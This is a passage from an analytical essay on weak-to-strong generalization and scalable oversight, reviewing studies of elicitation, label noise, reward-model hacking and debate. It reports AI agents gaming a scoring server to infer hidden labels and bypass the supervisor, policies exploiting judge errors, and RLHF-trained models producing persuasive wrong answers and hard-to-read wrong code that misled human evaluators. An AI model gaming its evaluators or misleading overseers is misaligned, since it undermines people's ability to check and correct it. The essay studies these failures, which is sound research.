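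The researchers asked whether comments in Civil Comments, a dataset of reader comments from news sites, were sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the labels for sexual explicitness. The ensembles that had worked on LIAR failed here, while bootstrapping had failed on LIAR. On the arithmetic task, an existing technique for suppressing distracting features made little difference.

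Labelled easy examples didn't reliably solve the problem either. They helped in a separate test, where methods had to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones after seeing few or no malicious examples. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on number comparisons scored 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and no other method exceeded 0.75. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe scored only 0.67.

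In a test that mixed mathematics with statements of political opinion, bootstrapped prompting also followed political leaning instead of truth. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. A developer without correct answers to compare against might never notice such a failure.

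### Whether these tests are fair to the hope

The tests of competing features used only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards. The 70-billion-parameter version was used only in the tests with malicious commands and political opinions. Neither model could reason step by step before answering, so judging a mathematics solution meant checking the working in a single pass, while matching the professor's answer required only comparing two numbers. If the model hadn't worked out which solution was correct, it had no truth feature for the tests to find.

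According to the 2022 study of contrast-consistent search, the method can succeed only if a model is able to evaluate whether a statement is true and actually does so. Larger models that reason first should meet this condition more often. Consistent with this, ICM improved with model size on TruthfulQA. It did moderately worse than training on true labels with an 8-billion-parameter model, and about as well with a 70-billion-parameter one. But larger models also know more about what people believe, so truth won't necessarily stand out more clearly from popular belief as models grow.

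The results also depend on which rival features were tested. Canavan and colleagues planted some and chose datasets with others because language models were already known to have trouble with them. The results show that a rival feature can stand out more than truth, but not how often this would happen in ordinary data. Truth also stood out fairly well when the rival was punctuation or tense, which were just as visible in the text.

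The study didn't test any method that trains on weak labels, which is its largest gap for weak-to-strong generalization. Its tests were harder than weak-to-strong training in one respect, because even flawed labels would soon rule out a professor's opinion that favours either solution at random as the feature to learn.

The experiments were easier in another respect. When the labels come from human raters, the feature "what a rater would say" matches them better than the truth does. The closest test of this is the weak-to-strong experiment that put the supervisor's answer in the prompt, where students recovered almost none of the gap. For the hope to hold, truth must therefore be more salient than human opinion by enough to make up for its worse fit to the labels, and none of these experiments measures that margin.

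### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even if truth is salient in current models, it may be less salient for knowledge beyond what people have. Burns and colleagues call this concern pretraining leakage, because their student models had probably seen similar questions answered in pretraining. A future model might acquire superhuman knowledge through reinforcement learning, or by finding patterns that nobody has described. It would never have seen anyone use that knowledge to answer a question, so the knowledge could be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting works best when the model has seen similar text.

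Their image experiment, with AlexNet as the weak supervisor, tests part of this concern. The two students were models from the DINO family. The researchers froze them and trained only a linear classifier on top of each, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs.

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
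| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students beat AlexNet. The stronger one gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of what it could have gained. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this result weighs slightly against the hope that elicitation gets easier as the gap between supervisor and student grows.

The experiment is also a favourable case because ImageNet's categories are mostly kinds of object that look different from one another, so a model can learn to group them from pictures alone. Sound and unsound bodies of safety research may not fall into such natural groups.

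The results on chess puzzles were less encouraging. Students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same models did without fine-tuning. The GPT-4 models had been trained on the moves that fairly strong players made in games, while the puzzles required the best move. But chess also differed from the language tasks in other ways, including the number of possible answers, so the result can't be attributed solely to missing examples of expert play. It does show that training on weak labels can make a model's existing knowledge less accessible.

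## Whether success on average is enough for alignment

Some recent student models have recovered almost the whole performance gap between their supervisor and a model trained on true labels, but their scores are averages over test questions. A high average is enough for some uses of AI, while for others it matters more which questions the student still gets wrong and whether another process will search for those questions.

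### Recovering nearly the whole gap

One such student comes from an experiment that Anthropic announced in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a model with half a billion parameters, to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base, which is eight times as large. The student had to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Burns and colleagues had usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap on this kind of task. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings. Their best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

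The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct. They could adjust each method's settings but not its design. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much less accurate on code. The researchers also applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

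The method in the Sonnet 4 trial had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example, and corrects the labels accordingly:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which response is better. Use several wordings and put the two responses in both orders. The average preference is a first estimate of the right answer.
2. Estimate the supervisor's error rates. These can vary with the supervisor's confidence, with the strength and stability of the strong model's preference, and with whether the two agree. Choose the error rates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable.
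3. Combine the first estimate with the supervisor's label by Bayes' rule, giving the label less weight where the supervisor seems unreliable.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat. The agents' version did this twice.

Suppose the strong model initially gives response A an 80% chance of being better, and the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor picks the better response only 60% of the time on examples like this one, the corrected probability that A is better is

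$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73.$$

If the supervisor is right 90% of the time on such examples, the probability falls to about 0.31, and the label B mostly stands.

None of these steps uses a true label. But the method can detect the supervisor's mistakes only by comparing the labels with the strong model's own predictions, so it would not correct a misconception that both share. On the Sonnet 4 data, the model's predictions were too weak to correct the labels much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those predictions badly, because they made the model choose A or B without reasoning first.

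True labels did help the agents choose between methods. The agents couldn't see the labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. Some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from how the PGR changed. Some trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the best. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and bypassed the supervisor entirely.

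Anthropic disqualified entries that bypassed the supervisor like this, and the best method's results on new tasks suggest that it didn't depend on tricks. But an agent that tries many methods and keeps the one with the highest score learns something from the true labels used to compute the scores. Nobody could supply those scores for superhuman work, so developers would have to choose a method on tasks that people can check and hope that it transfers. In this experiment, transfer ranged from nearly full recovery to harm.

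### Learning which labels to trust

The filter in *Trust Functions* uses true labels more explicitly. It is a small network that uses the weak teacher's internal activations at the end of an answer to predict whether the answer is right. It is trained on questions with known answers, which can come from a different dataset than the one it filters. For general knowledge, the researchers trained it on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, then applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets, where about 98% of the labels it kept were correct.

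The table gives average accuracy for a student with 14 billion parameters. Its teacher, with 0.6 billion, scored 52.6%.

| Student's training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.4% |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 86.0% |
| Weak labels the filter trusted | 87.1% |
| True labels | 87.0% |

The untrained student already has a PGR of 0.78 by the usual definition, and training on random weak labels raises it to 0.97. A PGR close to 1 can therefore mostly reflect what a student could do before any supervision. *Trust Functions* instead measures recovery from the untrained student's score. By this measure, the student recovered 87% of the possible gain with random weak labels and 101% with trusted ones.

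The filter needs labelled questions in the same format as the target task. It became less reliable when the researchers moved it between formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess, and for the main chess results they trained it on labelled puzzles from the same collection. The paper acknowledges that the method can't work where there are no true answers. It would also be harder to use with human supervisors, because developers can't read a person's internal activations and would have to rely on outward signs such as stated confidence.

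On chess, the filter also favoured easier puzzles. This is sensible because the teacher is more often right about them, but it removes most of the hardest cases from the training data.

### The same average with different errors

The supervisor in the earlier PGR example is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no cases. At least two quite different students could be right on 84 of them.

| | First student | Second student |
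|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's 40 mistakes that the student fixes | 24 | 34 |
| Supervisor's 60 right answers that the student gets wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Student's errors in total | 16 | 16 |
| Errors that the supervisor would recognise | 0 | 10 |

Both students have a PGR of 0.8, but the first student's 16 errors are all on cases the supervisor also gets wrong. If the supervisor reviewed this student's answers, they would object to 24 of them, all correct, and approve all 16 errors. Acting on the review would undo the whole improvement. The second student also makes 16 errors, but the supervisor could catch most of them.

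Researchers can tell these students apart in an experiment because they have the true labels. When people are the supervisors and nobody has more accurate labels, the first student's errors would go undetected. Sixteen undetected errors in 100 may still be much better than the supervisor's 40, as long as the mix of cases doesn't change after training.

### When a model searches for the judge's mistakes

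That condition fails when the student is used as a judge, such as the reward model in RLHF, because training the policy, the model that writes the answers, changes which answers the judge scores.

Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. On a test set where half the answers are correct, the judge is right 99% of the time. But suppose a policy can't solve a question and keeps offering different wrong answers until the judge accepts one. If each has an independent 2% chance of being accepted, the policy has about an 87% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning does something similar, and then makes the kinds of answers that were accepted more common. This optimisation pressure partly recreates the adversary assumed in the impossibility proofs, even if nobody wants the judge to fail.

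A judge's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on cases that another system produces, just as people's error rate on Irving's ordinary questions is a poor guide to their error rate on the questions that debaters choose. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) measured this in robot control. One scorer, trained on 500 preference labels, was 88% accurate on held-out data, but when a planner proposed 256 plans, the scorer's ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true rewards. Another scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 on its labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

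In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics problems, with a larger model as the judge. The judge saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. In one pairing of model and judge, the judge accepted 69% of solutions to new problems before training and 90% after, while the share that were correct went from 61% to 59%. When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 points. One solution that a stronger judge wrongly accepted set out every step properly but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

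Wang found that, within a family of models, larger judges accepted fewer of the wrong answers that training had produced. Adding more judges may help less. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a panel of three judges from different model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that a model had learned to produce, even though all three had to agree. The judges missed many of the same errors, and human raters may do the same.

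### Answers that convince people

People are the judges that matter most for alignment. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested them on two tasks. In the first, 35 evaluators had three minutes each to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Training made the models' answers more persuasive but barely more accurate.

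| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

For programming, the researchers rewarded the models for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests themselves. After training, the models wrote programs that were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote while still being wrong. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

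Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the reading experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, but during RLHF the model saw only the first 482, so it usually could not have known the right answer. The reward models didn't see the passage, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When the researchers re-ran the experiment, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

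They then repeated the version with the general reward model, but used a newer language model that could reason before answering and gave both models the full passage. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the version with the task-specific reward model. The original researchers replied that truncating long texts is common in practice, and that they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people with no time to check it.

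The reading result shows what a model learns when it can't find the right answer and its judge can't check. It is therefore poor evidence about a student that knows the truth, which weak-to-strong generalization depends on. The programming result is stronger evidence, but it partly shares this weakness because the training setup cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that these experiments show how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

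In May 2026 Bowkis and colleagues applied the argument to AI systems that do safety research. Developers train these systems on human approval, so the mistakes that survive training will resemble the ones reviewers miss. This can happen even if training introduces no new kinds of mistakes. Suppose a research agent makes 100 mistakes and reviewers can spot 80 of them. If training removes those 80, the agent's work is much better, but reviewers will catch none of the 20 mistakes that remain. A clean review would then show only that training had removed the mistakes reviewers can spot.

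Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make some mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers may not think to look for. If ten research papers share an unnoticed false assumption, each can pass a careful review while the overall conclusion is wrong.

### Failures outside the supervisor's knowledge

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* whether a student behaves well mainly in cases its supervisor can judge. A weak model taught a stronger one to prefer harmless responses while a second objective worked against this. In one version, whenever the student leaned towards a harmful response, training pushed it further in that direction. In a more realistic version, the student also learned from examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

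Yang and colleagues compared each student with one that had no second objective, and picked out the questions where the conflict between objectives had changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their "deception score" is the fraction of these questions to which the strong model knows the answer and the supervisor doesn't. They counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on true labels, it gave the right response a confidence of at least 0.75.

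In the reward-modelling tests, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the weakest model was the supervisor. The scores rose as the gap between student and supervisor grew. Part of this rise is unavoidable, because a stronger student knows more things that its supervisor doesn't, so more of its failures would fall among those things by chance. But in Yang and colleagues' plotted comparison, the score grew faster than the set of things only the student knew. They concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

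A simpler explanation would also fit, and it doesn't require the student to have any information about what its supervisor knows. Where a supervisor is unsure, its labels give only a weak or inconsistent training signal towards the right answer, so a competing objective will determine the student's answers there first. This could also explain why it didn't help to train only on labels that the supervisor had got right with high confidence, since that removes even the weak signal on the uncertain cases. Placing a model of intermediate strength between supervisor and student lowered the scores but left plenty of room for improvement.

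The experiment is therefore weak evidence of deception in the ordinary sense, but better evidence that conflicting objectives, which real training always contains, can cause damage where the supervisor is least able to notice it.

### What repeated supervision can repair

Developers can use more than one round of weak labels. *Trust Functions* also tests a chain in which each student becomes the teacher of a slightly larger model. The 14-billion-parameter model at the end of the chain solved 48.2% of chess puzzles, compared with 44.1% when the smallest teacher supervised it directly and 40.0% when it was trained on an equal number of true labels. Each link used a filter trained on puzzles with known solutions, so the chain shows that gains can accumulate when developers can check some of the work at every stage.

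Developers can also ask a weak supervisor for criticism, which is easier to give than a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model criticise a stronger model's answers, which the stronger model then revised. This raised the stronger model's score from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions. On competition mathematics, a critic that could solve 40% of the problems helped raise a model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%.

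Some of that improvement may come just from having a second attempt, which the experiment didn't test separately. On the instruction test, the score was 68.3% even with critiques chosen, where possible, because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Jin and colleagues also trained the stronger model to do without the critic, but they kept only critiques that had led to a correct answer, which again requires someone to know the answer. Still, a person who couldn't write or fully judge a long program might notice that it ignores one of their requirements, and developers can use that kind of help alongside weak-to-strong training.

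Repetition corrects errors only if someone finds them in time. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an aether that carried light, and that later experiments and theory led physicists to abandon it. That mistake did no great harm in the meantime, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

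### Which uses can rely on an average

A good average is enough when errors do little harm, people find them later, and nothing is searching for inputs that cause them. Suppose a student model sorts bug reports for a software company and misfiles 16 of every 100, while its supervisor misfiled 40. Engineers will notice a misplaced report when it reaches them, send it on, and perhaps add it to the next round of training data. It would be foolish to reject this student because it would fail on some possible set of bug reports.

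The risk of catastrophe depends on the number of decisions as well as the error rate. If each decision has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in 1,000 decisions is 63%. An average success rate of 99.9% would therefore be unacceptable here, even though it would be excellent for sorting bug reports.

| Use of the student | How errors come to light | What searches for them | Is a good average enough? |
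|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bug reports | Soon, at little cost | Nothing | Yes |
| Suggesting experiments that people will run | When the experiment fails | Little, unless training rewards persuasive proposals | Usually |
| Acting as the reward model for another AI | Only if someone has better judgement than the raters | The policy in training | Only under light optimisation or with fresh, reliable labels |
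| Judging whether a new AI is safe to release | Possibly after serious harm | Any process that rewards reassuring assessments | No |

Optimists are right about the first two uses and pessimists about the last. For reward models, the answer depends on how heavily developers optimise the policy against them. In the summarization experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, light optimisation helped but heavier optimisation did harm. Developers could stop before the harm began if they knew where that point was, but for work that people misjudge, human ratings could keep rising after the true quality had begun to fall.

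## What evidence would show how human supervision will generalize

The two positions lead to different predictions about students trained by people, and researchers can test these predictions on any task where someone knows the right answers. Several studies have run parts of the necessary experiments, but usually with supervisors or students that differed from the ones that matter for alignment.

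### Rival predictions

| What the experimenter changes | If training mainly teaches the student to predict its supervisor | If training mainly elicits what the student knows |
|---|---|---|
| Larger student | It copies more of the supervisor's mistakes | It copies fewer, or about as many |
| More labels | Copying keeps increasing and true accuracy eventually falls | Copying stays low and accuracy levels off near the ceiling |
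| More knowledge about the supervisor | Copying increases | Little changes |
| Mistakes that are easier to predict, at the same error rate | Copying increases sharply | Copying increases only when the mistakes are very obvious |

A measure of copying should leave out mistakes the student would have made anyway. An experimenter can estimate these by training an identical model, a twin, on true labels. Suppose that on the yes-or-no questions the supervisor gets wrong, the student gives the supervisor's answer 65% of the time and the twin gives it 30% of the time. The earlier formula for agreement with a supervisor's mistakes then gives the share $k$ that the student copied:

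$$0.65 = k + (1-k) \times 0.30, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{0.65 - 0.30}{1 - 0.30} = 0.5.$$

Existing results count against the extreme form of each position. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students agreed with fewer of a small model's mistakes, but students barely improved on a supervisor whose answers appeared in the prompt. Human mistakes are probably harder to predict than an answer in the prompt and easier to predict than a small model's errors, so these results leave a wide range of possible outcomes for human supervision.

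### People in place of the small model

The most direct test uses people as the weak supervisors. Non-experts label several thousand questions, and a strong model is trained on their labels. Experts provide the true answers, which are used to score the model and to train a twin for comparison. If the model mainly learns to predict its supervisors, it should be about as accurate as they are and share their mistakes. If training elicits what the model already knows, its accuracy should come close to the twin's.

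Burns and colleagues suggested using third-grade children to supervise the strongest available models. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed a related design, which uses tasks that specialists could do but unaided people and the AI systems of the time could not. A test of weak-to-strong generalization also needs a student that knows more than its supervisors. According to the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, good test tasks come from the real world, are too hard for people to judge directly, and have some kind of ground truth.

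*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) offers some suitable material. It contains correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on what is wrong. Some of the programming examples reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify the bug. These could show whether a student has learned to find flaws or only to guess verdicts. Experts marked about 2,400 samples as reliable. If researchers kept half for testing and non-experts were wrong on a quarter of those, there would be about 300 mistakes, enough to estimate to within about 6 percentage points how often a student copies them. The remaining 1,200 or so samples would be too few to test how copying changes over thousands of labels.

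The main confound is that a student model can beat the typical rater just by averaging out individual raters' mistakes. Researchers should therefore have several people answer each test question and compare the student with the majority answer as well as with individuals.

The closest existing study is the blogger experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, where the student was far better than its human supervisors. Putting their labels in the student's prompt did not bring out its full ability.

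However, the five annotators labelled only 48 examples for the prompt, each a choice between two posts, and got 53.8% of them right (about 26, when guessing would give 24). Labels this close to chance hardly indicate what the task is, so the model could have failed without copying the annotators. The experiment shows that people can be too weak to elicit a skill, but not whether the model failed because it copied them or because their labels told it too little about the task.

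*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tests how well models compare chat responses after training on different labels. Each human training label came from one person, and the correct answer for each test example was the majority view of four people. A student trained on human labels scored 65.5%, one trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 65.2%, and the paper's unsupervised method did slightly better than both. So the human labels were not the best available way to elicit this judgement. But because the test treats the majority view as correct, it can't detect a mistake that most people make.

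In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025) found weak-to-strong generalization on tasks closer to practical alignment. More realistic tasks help, but we still need to test more realistic supervisors.

### Keeping the accuracy and scrambling the mistakes

An error-matched control shows how much the pattern of human mistakes matters. Researchers count the mistakes in a set of human labels, then add the same number of mistakes at random to a set of true labels. They train one copy of the student model on each set. If students copy people's mistakes, the human labels should produce a much worse student; otherwise, the two students should perform similarly.

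Wei, Zhu and colleagues ran this test in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), using 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. Three paid workers labelled each picture. The scrambled labels preserved how often workers confused each pair of categories, such as deer with horses, but spread the errors without regard to which deer looked like horses. The student was ResNet-34, a standard image classifier.

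| Source of labels | Correct labels | Student with human mistakes | Student with scrambled mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 91.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per picture | 82.8% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 59.8% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

The same classifier reached 92.9% when trained on true labels. If we assume that workers would be as accurate on the test pictures as on the training pictures, the PGR was about 0.2 with one worker's labels and about 0.8 with the scrambled version. The pattern of the mistakes therefore prevented most of the student's possible gain. With the majority labels, the student did worse than its supervisors.

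But the training method mattered as much as the pattern of mistakes. DivideMix, a method that picks out labels likely to be correct before using the rest of the data, reached 95.2% accuracy with one worker's labels, less than half a point below its result with scrambled labels. On a version of the task with 100 categories, ordinary training did only 1.2 points worse with human mistakes than with scrambled labels.

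A larger study on text found a bigger effect that was harder to remove. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab et al., 2024) used about 500,000 product titles from an online marketplace, 15% of which sellers had listed in the wrong category. The student, a pretrained text model, scored 74.9% when trained on correct categories, 63.7% with the sellers' mistakes, and between 70.8% and 72.0% with four kinds of artificial mistakes at the same rate. One kind swapped the categories the model was most likely to confuse, and even this lowered the score by only about 4 points. Nine established methods for handling wrong labels barely helped with the real mistakes.

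On new products that sellers had put in the wrong category, the students gave the same wrong category up to 70% of the time, compared with at most 8% for artificial mistakes. This gap suggests that the students copied the sellers' mistakes, but two features of the study weaken the evidence. The sellers were right 85% of the time, more often than a student trained on correct categories, so the study tested strong supervisors and a weak student. Rączkowska and colleagues also took the correct listings from popular products and the wrong ones from complaints and clean-ups, so the two groups may differ in other ways. A student trained on correct categories might also have given many of the sellers' wrong answers, because a safety shoe that a seller lists under ankle boots may look like an ankle boot.

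*NoisywikiHow* (2023) reports the opposite result, that a model generalizes much better under "real-world" mistakes than under random ones at the same rate. But Rączkowska and colleagues point out that the dataset's makers added these mistakes artificially after people had cleaned the data. The result therefore provides little evidence about the mistakes people make.

A student can fit a wrong label by memorising that one example, which does no harm on other questions, or by learning a pattern. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) distinguishes the two by comparing how likely a model is to predict a label when the example is in its training data and when it isn't. On the photographs that Wei and colleagues used, models predicted more of the human mistakes than of the artificial ones even without seeing the example. For instance, some deer formed a tight group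 that the model learned to call horses. But a larger share of the human mistakes than of the artificial ones also needed memorising, which surprised the researchers. Human errors seem to be a mixture of the two kinds, so an experiment that measures only how well a student fits its training labels will overstate the harmful part.

Scrambling the mistakes can also make labels worse. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, models given labels from the study's own method did much better than models given equally accurate labels with random mistakes. The method's mistakes probably fit the model's understanding of the task, so they didn't obscure what the task was. The models also learned from examples in a prompt, which can hold perhaps 160, too few for random mistakes to cancel out. An error-matched test should therefore use thousands of labels. With too few, random mistakes may look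 as harmful as patterned ones only because they haven't cancelled out.

### Sweeps over labels, size and familiarity

A sweep would repeat the experiment with different numbers of human labels (for example, 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000) and several sizes of student model from the same family. Each student needs a control, an identical model trained on the same number of true labels. If the description-length argument is right, larger students should start copying human errors after fewer labels, because they have already learned more about people. If the labels mainly elicit what students already know, larger students should stay closer to their controls than smaller ones do, at every number of labels.

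A larger model knows more about both the task and people, so comparing models of different sizes can't show which kind of knowledge affects how much a student copies its supervisor's mistakes. Researchers could separate the two by giving one copy of the student extra training on things the same raters have written or labelled on unrelated subjects. That should improve its model of the raters without teaching it the task. If it then copies more of their mistakes than an otherwise identical student does, familiarity with the raters is the cause. A third copy, trained on similar material from other people, would control for the effect of extra training.

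Researchers should also separate the effect of new labels from the effect of repeating old ones. In the product study, agreement with sellers' mistakes rose throughout ten passes over the same data. This rise resembles the effect of adding labels, but some of it may come from repetition. None of the studies with human labels varied the number of labels and the size of a large language model together, and none varied how much the student had learned about its raters.

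### Which answer the model is using

Researchers could also check whether the student represents "this is true" separately from "a person would say this". They would need questions on which experts and ordinary raters disagree, since the two features are hard to tell apart on other questions. They could fit one probe to the true answers and another to the raters' answers, before and after training the student on human labels.

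Researchers can test which feature the student's answers depend on by altering its representations of what is true and what a person would say, one at a time. If the student is predicting its raters, altering the "person would say" feature should change its answers, and altering the truth feature should have little effect. If it is reporting what it knows, the reverse should happen. Finding a probe for each feature would not show which position is right, because both positions allow a capable model to represent both features.

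Burns and colleagues ran half of this test. They found that a probe could read the true answers from the student more easily after the student was trained on weak labels. A matching probe for the supervisor's answers would show whether those also became easier to read, and whether they did so by a larger margin. The main confound, as with other truth probes, is that either probe might detect something that only correlates with the intended feature. Testing the probes on new subjects and on negated statements would reduce this risk without removing it.

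### Theorems that software can check

The tests so far rely on experts who know the answers, so they can't use questions that are too hard for experts. Mathematics now offers a way around this, because by late 2026 AI systems were proving results beyond most experts and software could check the proofs. Researchers can therefore measure how accurately people judge a stronger model's proofs, even when no person could determine whether those proofs are correct.

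An experiment could start with lemmas, the small claims used to build long proofs. Researchers would choose some that a model has formally proved and others that it has formally refuted, and give mathematicians from nearby fields an argument for each in ordinary mathematical language. They would have an hour per lemma to judge whether it is true. The student would be trained on their verdicts, and an identical model on the proof checker's. If the student learns to predict its supervisors' verdicts, it should accept the false lemmas that mathematicians find convincing. If training elicits its own judgement, it should reject many of them. Convincing false arguments should not be hard to find, since Bowkis and colleagues list them among the errors that AI models already make.

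The mathematicians should judge whether each lemma is true, not whether its written proof is correct, because the checker certifies only the formal proof, and a true lemma can have a faulty written one. Someone also has to confirm that each formal statement means the same as the written one. The test would include only lemmas that a model could settle, which would leave out the hardest.

The most serious confound is how the student learned mathematics. If developers trained it with rewards from a proof checker, it may represent mathematical truth far more prominently than truth about other subjects, so good results would be weak evidence about other kinds of question. Bad results would be more informative, because a student that copies mathematicians' mistakes about clear, checkable claims is unlikely to do better on vague ones, unless people's mistakes about vague claims are harder to predict.

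No proof checker can establish whether a program does what its user wanted, or whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't directly measure generalization to a task if they can't evaluate performance on that task. Suppose developers want a model that can design an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is easy to score. But if those tests don't reliably measure honesty, learning to predict their results may not help the model design an experiment that does.

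Some people hope that training models on a growing number of checkable tasks will improve their judgement on tasks that can't be checked, and cite how well models already write. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can judge writing fairly well, so models could have learned it from reliable feedback. They suggest two better substitutes for tasks that nobody can score. One is work that experts can judge and non-experts can't. The other is research completed after a model's training data ends. The model has to make the judgement calls that the original researchers faced, and later results show which were right. This second substitute would test vaguer judgements than mathematics does, but it leaves out research questions that are still unresolved.

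### An error rate without an answer key

Debate theorists face the same limit when they assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. In the discussion of *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose $\varepsilon$. Irving wanted an assumption that experiments could verify, but for many of the questions people would have to answer, there are no true answers to compare theirs with.

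Irving gave two replies. More resources, such as larger teams with more expertise and time, sometimes produce more accurate answers. If researchers also know which questions the system will ask, which is hard, they can get some idea of $\varepsilon$ by comparing ordinary answers with these more accurate ones.

This helps most when the better answers have a low, known error rate. Suppose ordinary raters and an expensive panel disagree on 8% of yes-or-no questions. If the panel is wrong on 1%, the raters must be wrong on between 7% and 9%. If nobody knows the panel's error rate, we can conclude only that the two error rates add up to at least 8%. Both groups could give the same wrong answer on another 20% of questions, and they would still disagree on 8%.

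Researchers could keep giving supervisors more resources and see whether their answers stop changing. Stable answers would give some reassurance on questions where extra effort usually exposes mistakes, such as whether a program has a bug. But answers also stop changing when everyone shares a misconception. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues on law, surgery and Lojban, extra time made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

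Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that $\varepsilon$ is too simple, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation produces especially predictable ones. Researchers could vary time limits and pressure on questions with known answers to learn which conditions produce which mistakes, then avoid the worst conditions elsewhere. They would still have to assume that the same conditions cause the same mistakes on questions nobody can check.

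Irving also suggested tuning $\varepsilon$ by usefulness. Developers would raise it until the system stopped making progress on the work they wanted, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. This would give the most protection against human error that still leaves the system useful. Irving said the option was not amazing, but expected developers to need it for many safety settings.

The procedure doesn't measure people's error rate. Suppose people are wrong on 3% of the relevant questions and the system stops being useful when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 2%. Developers would set $\varepsilon$ just below 2%, and nothing in the procedure would reveal that the protection is too weak. Someone also has to recognise progress, which is hard in safety research for the same reason that its labels are unreliable.

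Wei Dai gave an example of how low the useful limit might be. In it, the people are replaced by an oracle that can tell whether any program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The oracle's answers about related programs are a tiny fraction of all its answers, so a very small $\varepsilon$ would let Bob overwrite every one that matters. Alice could then win only by proving her claim without the oracle. Wei Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was. If it applies, tuning by usefulness could leave almost no allowance for human error on the questions where people's judgement is most needed.

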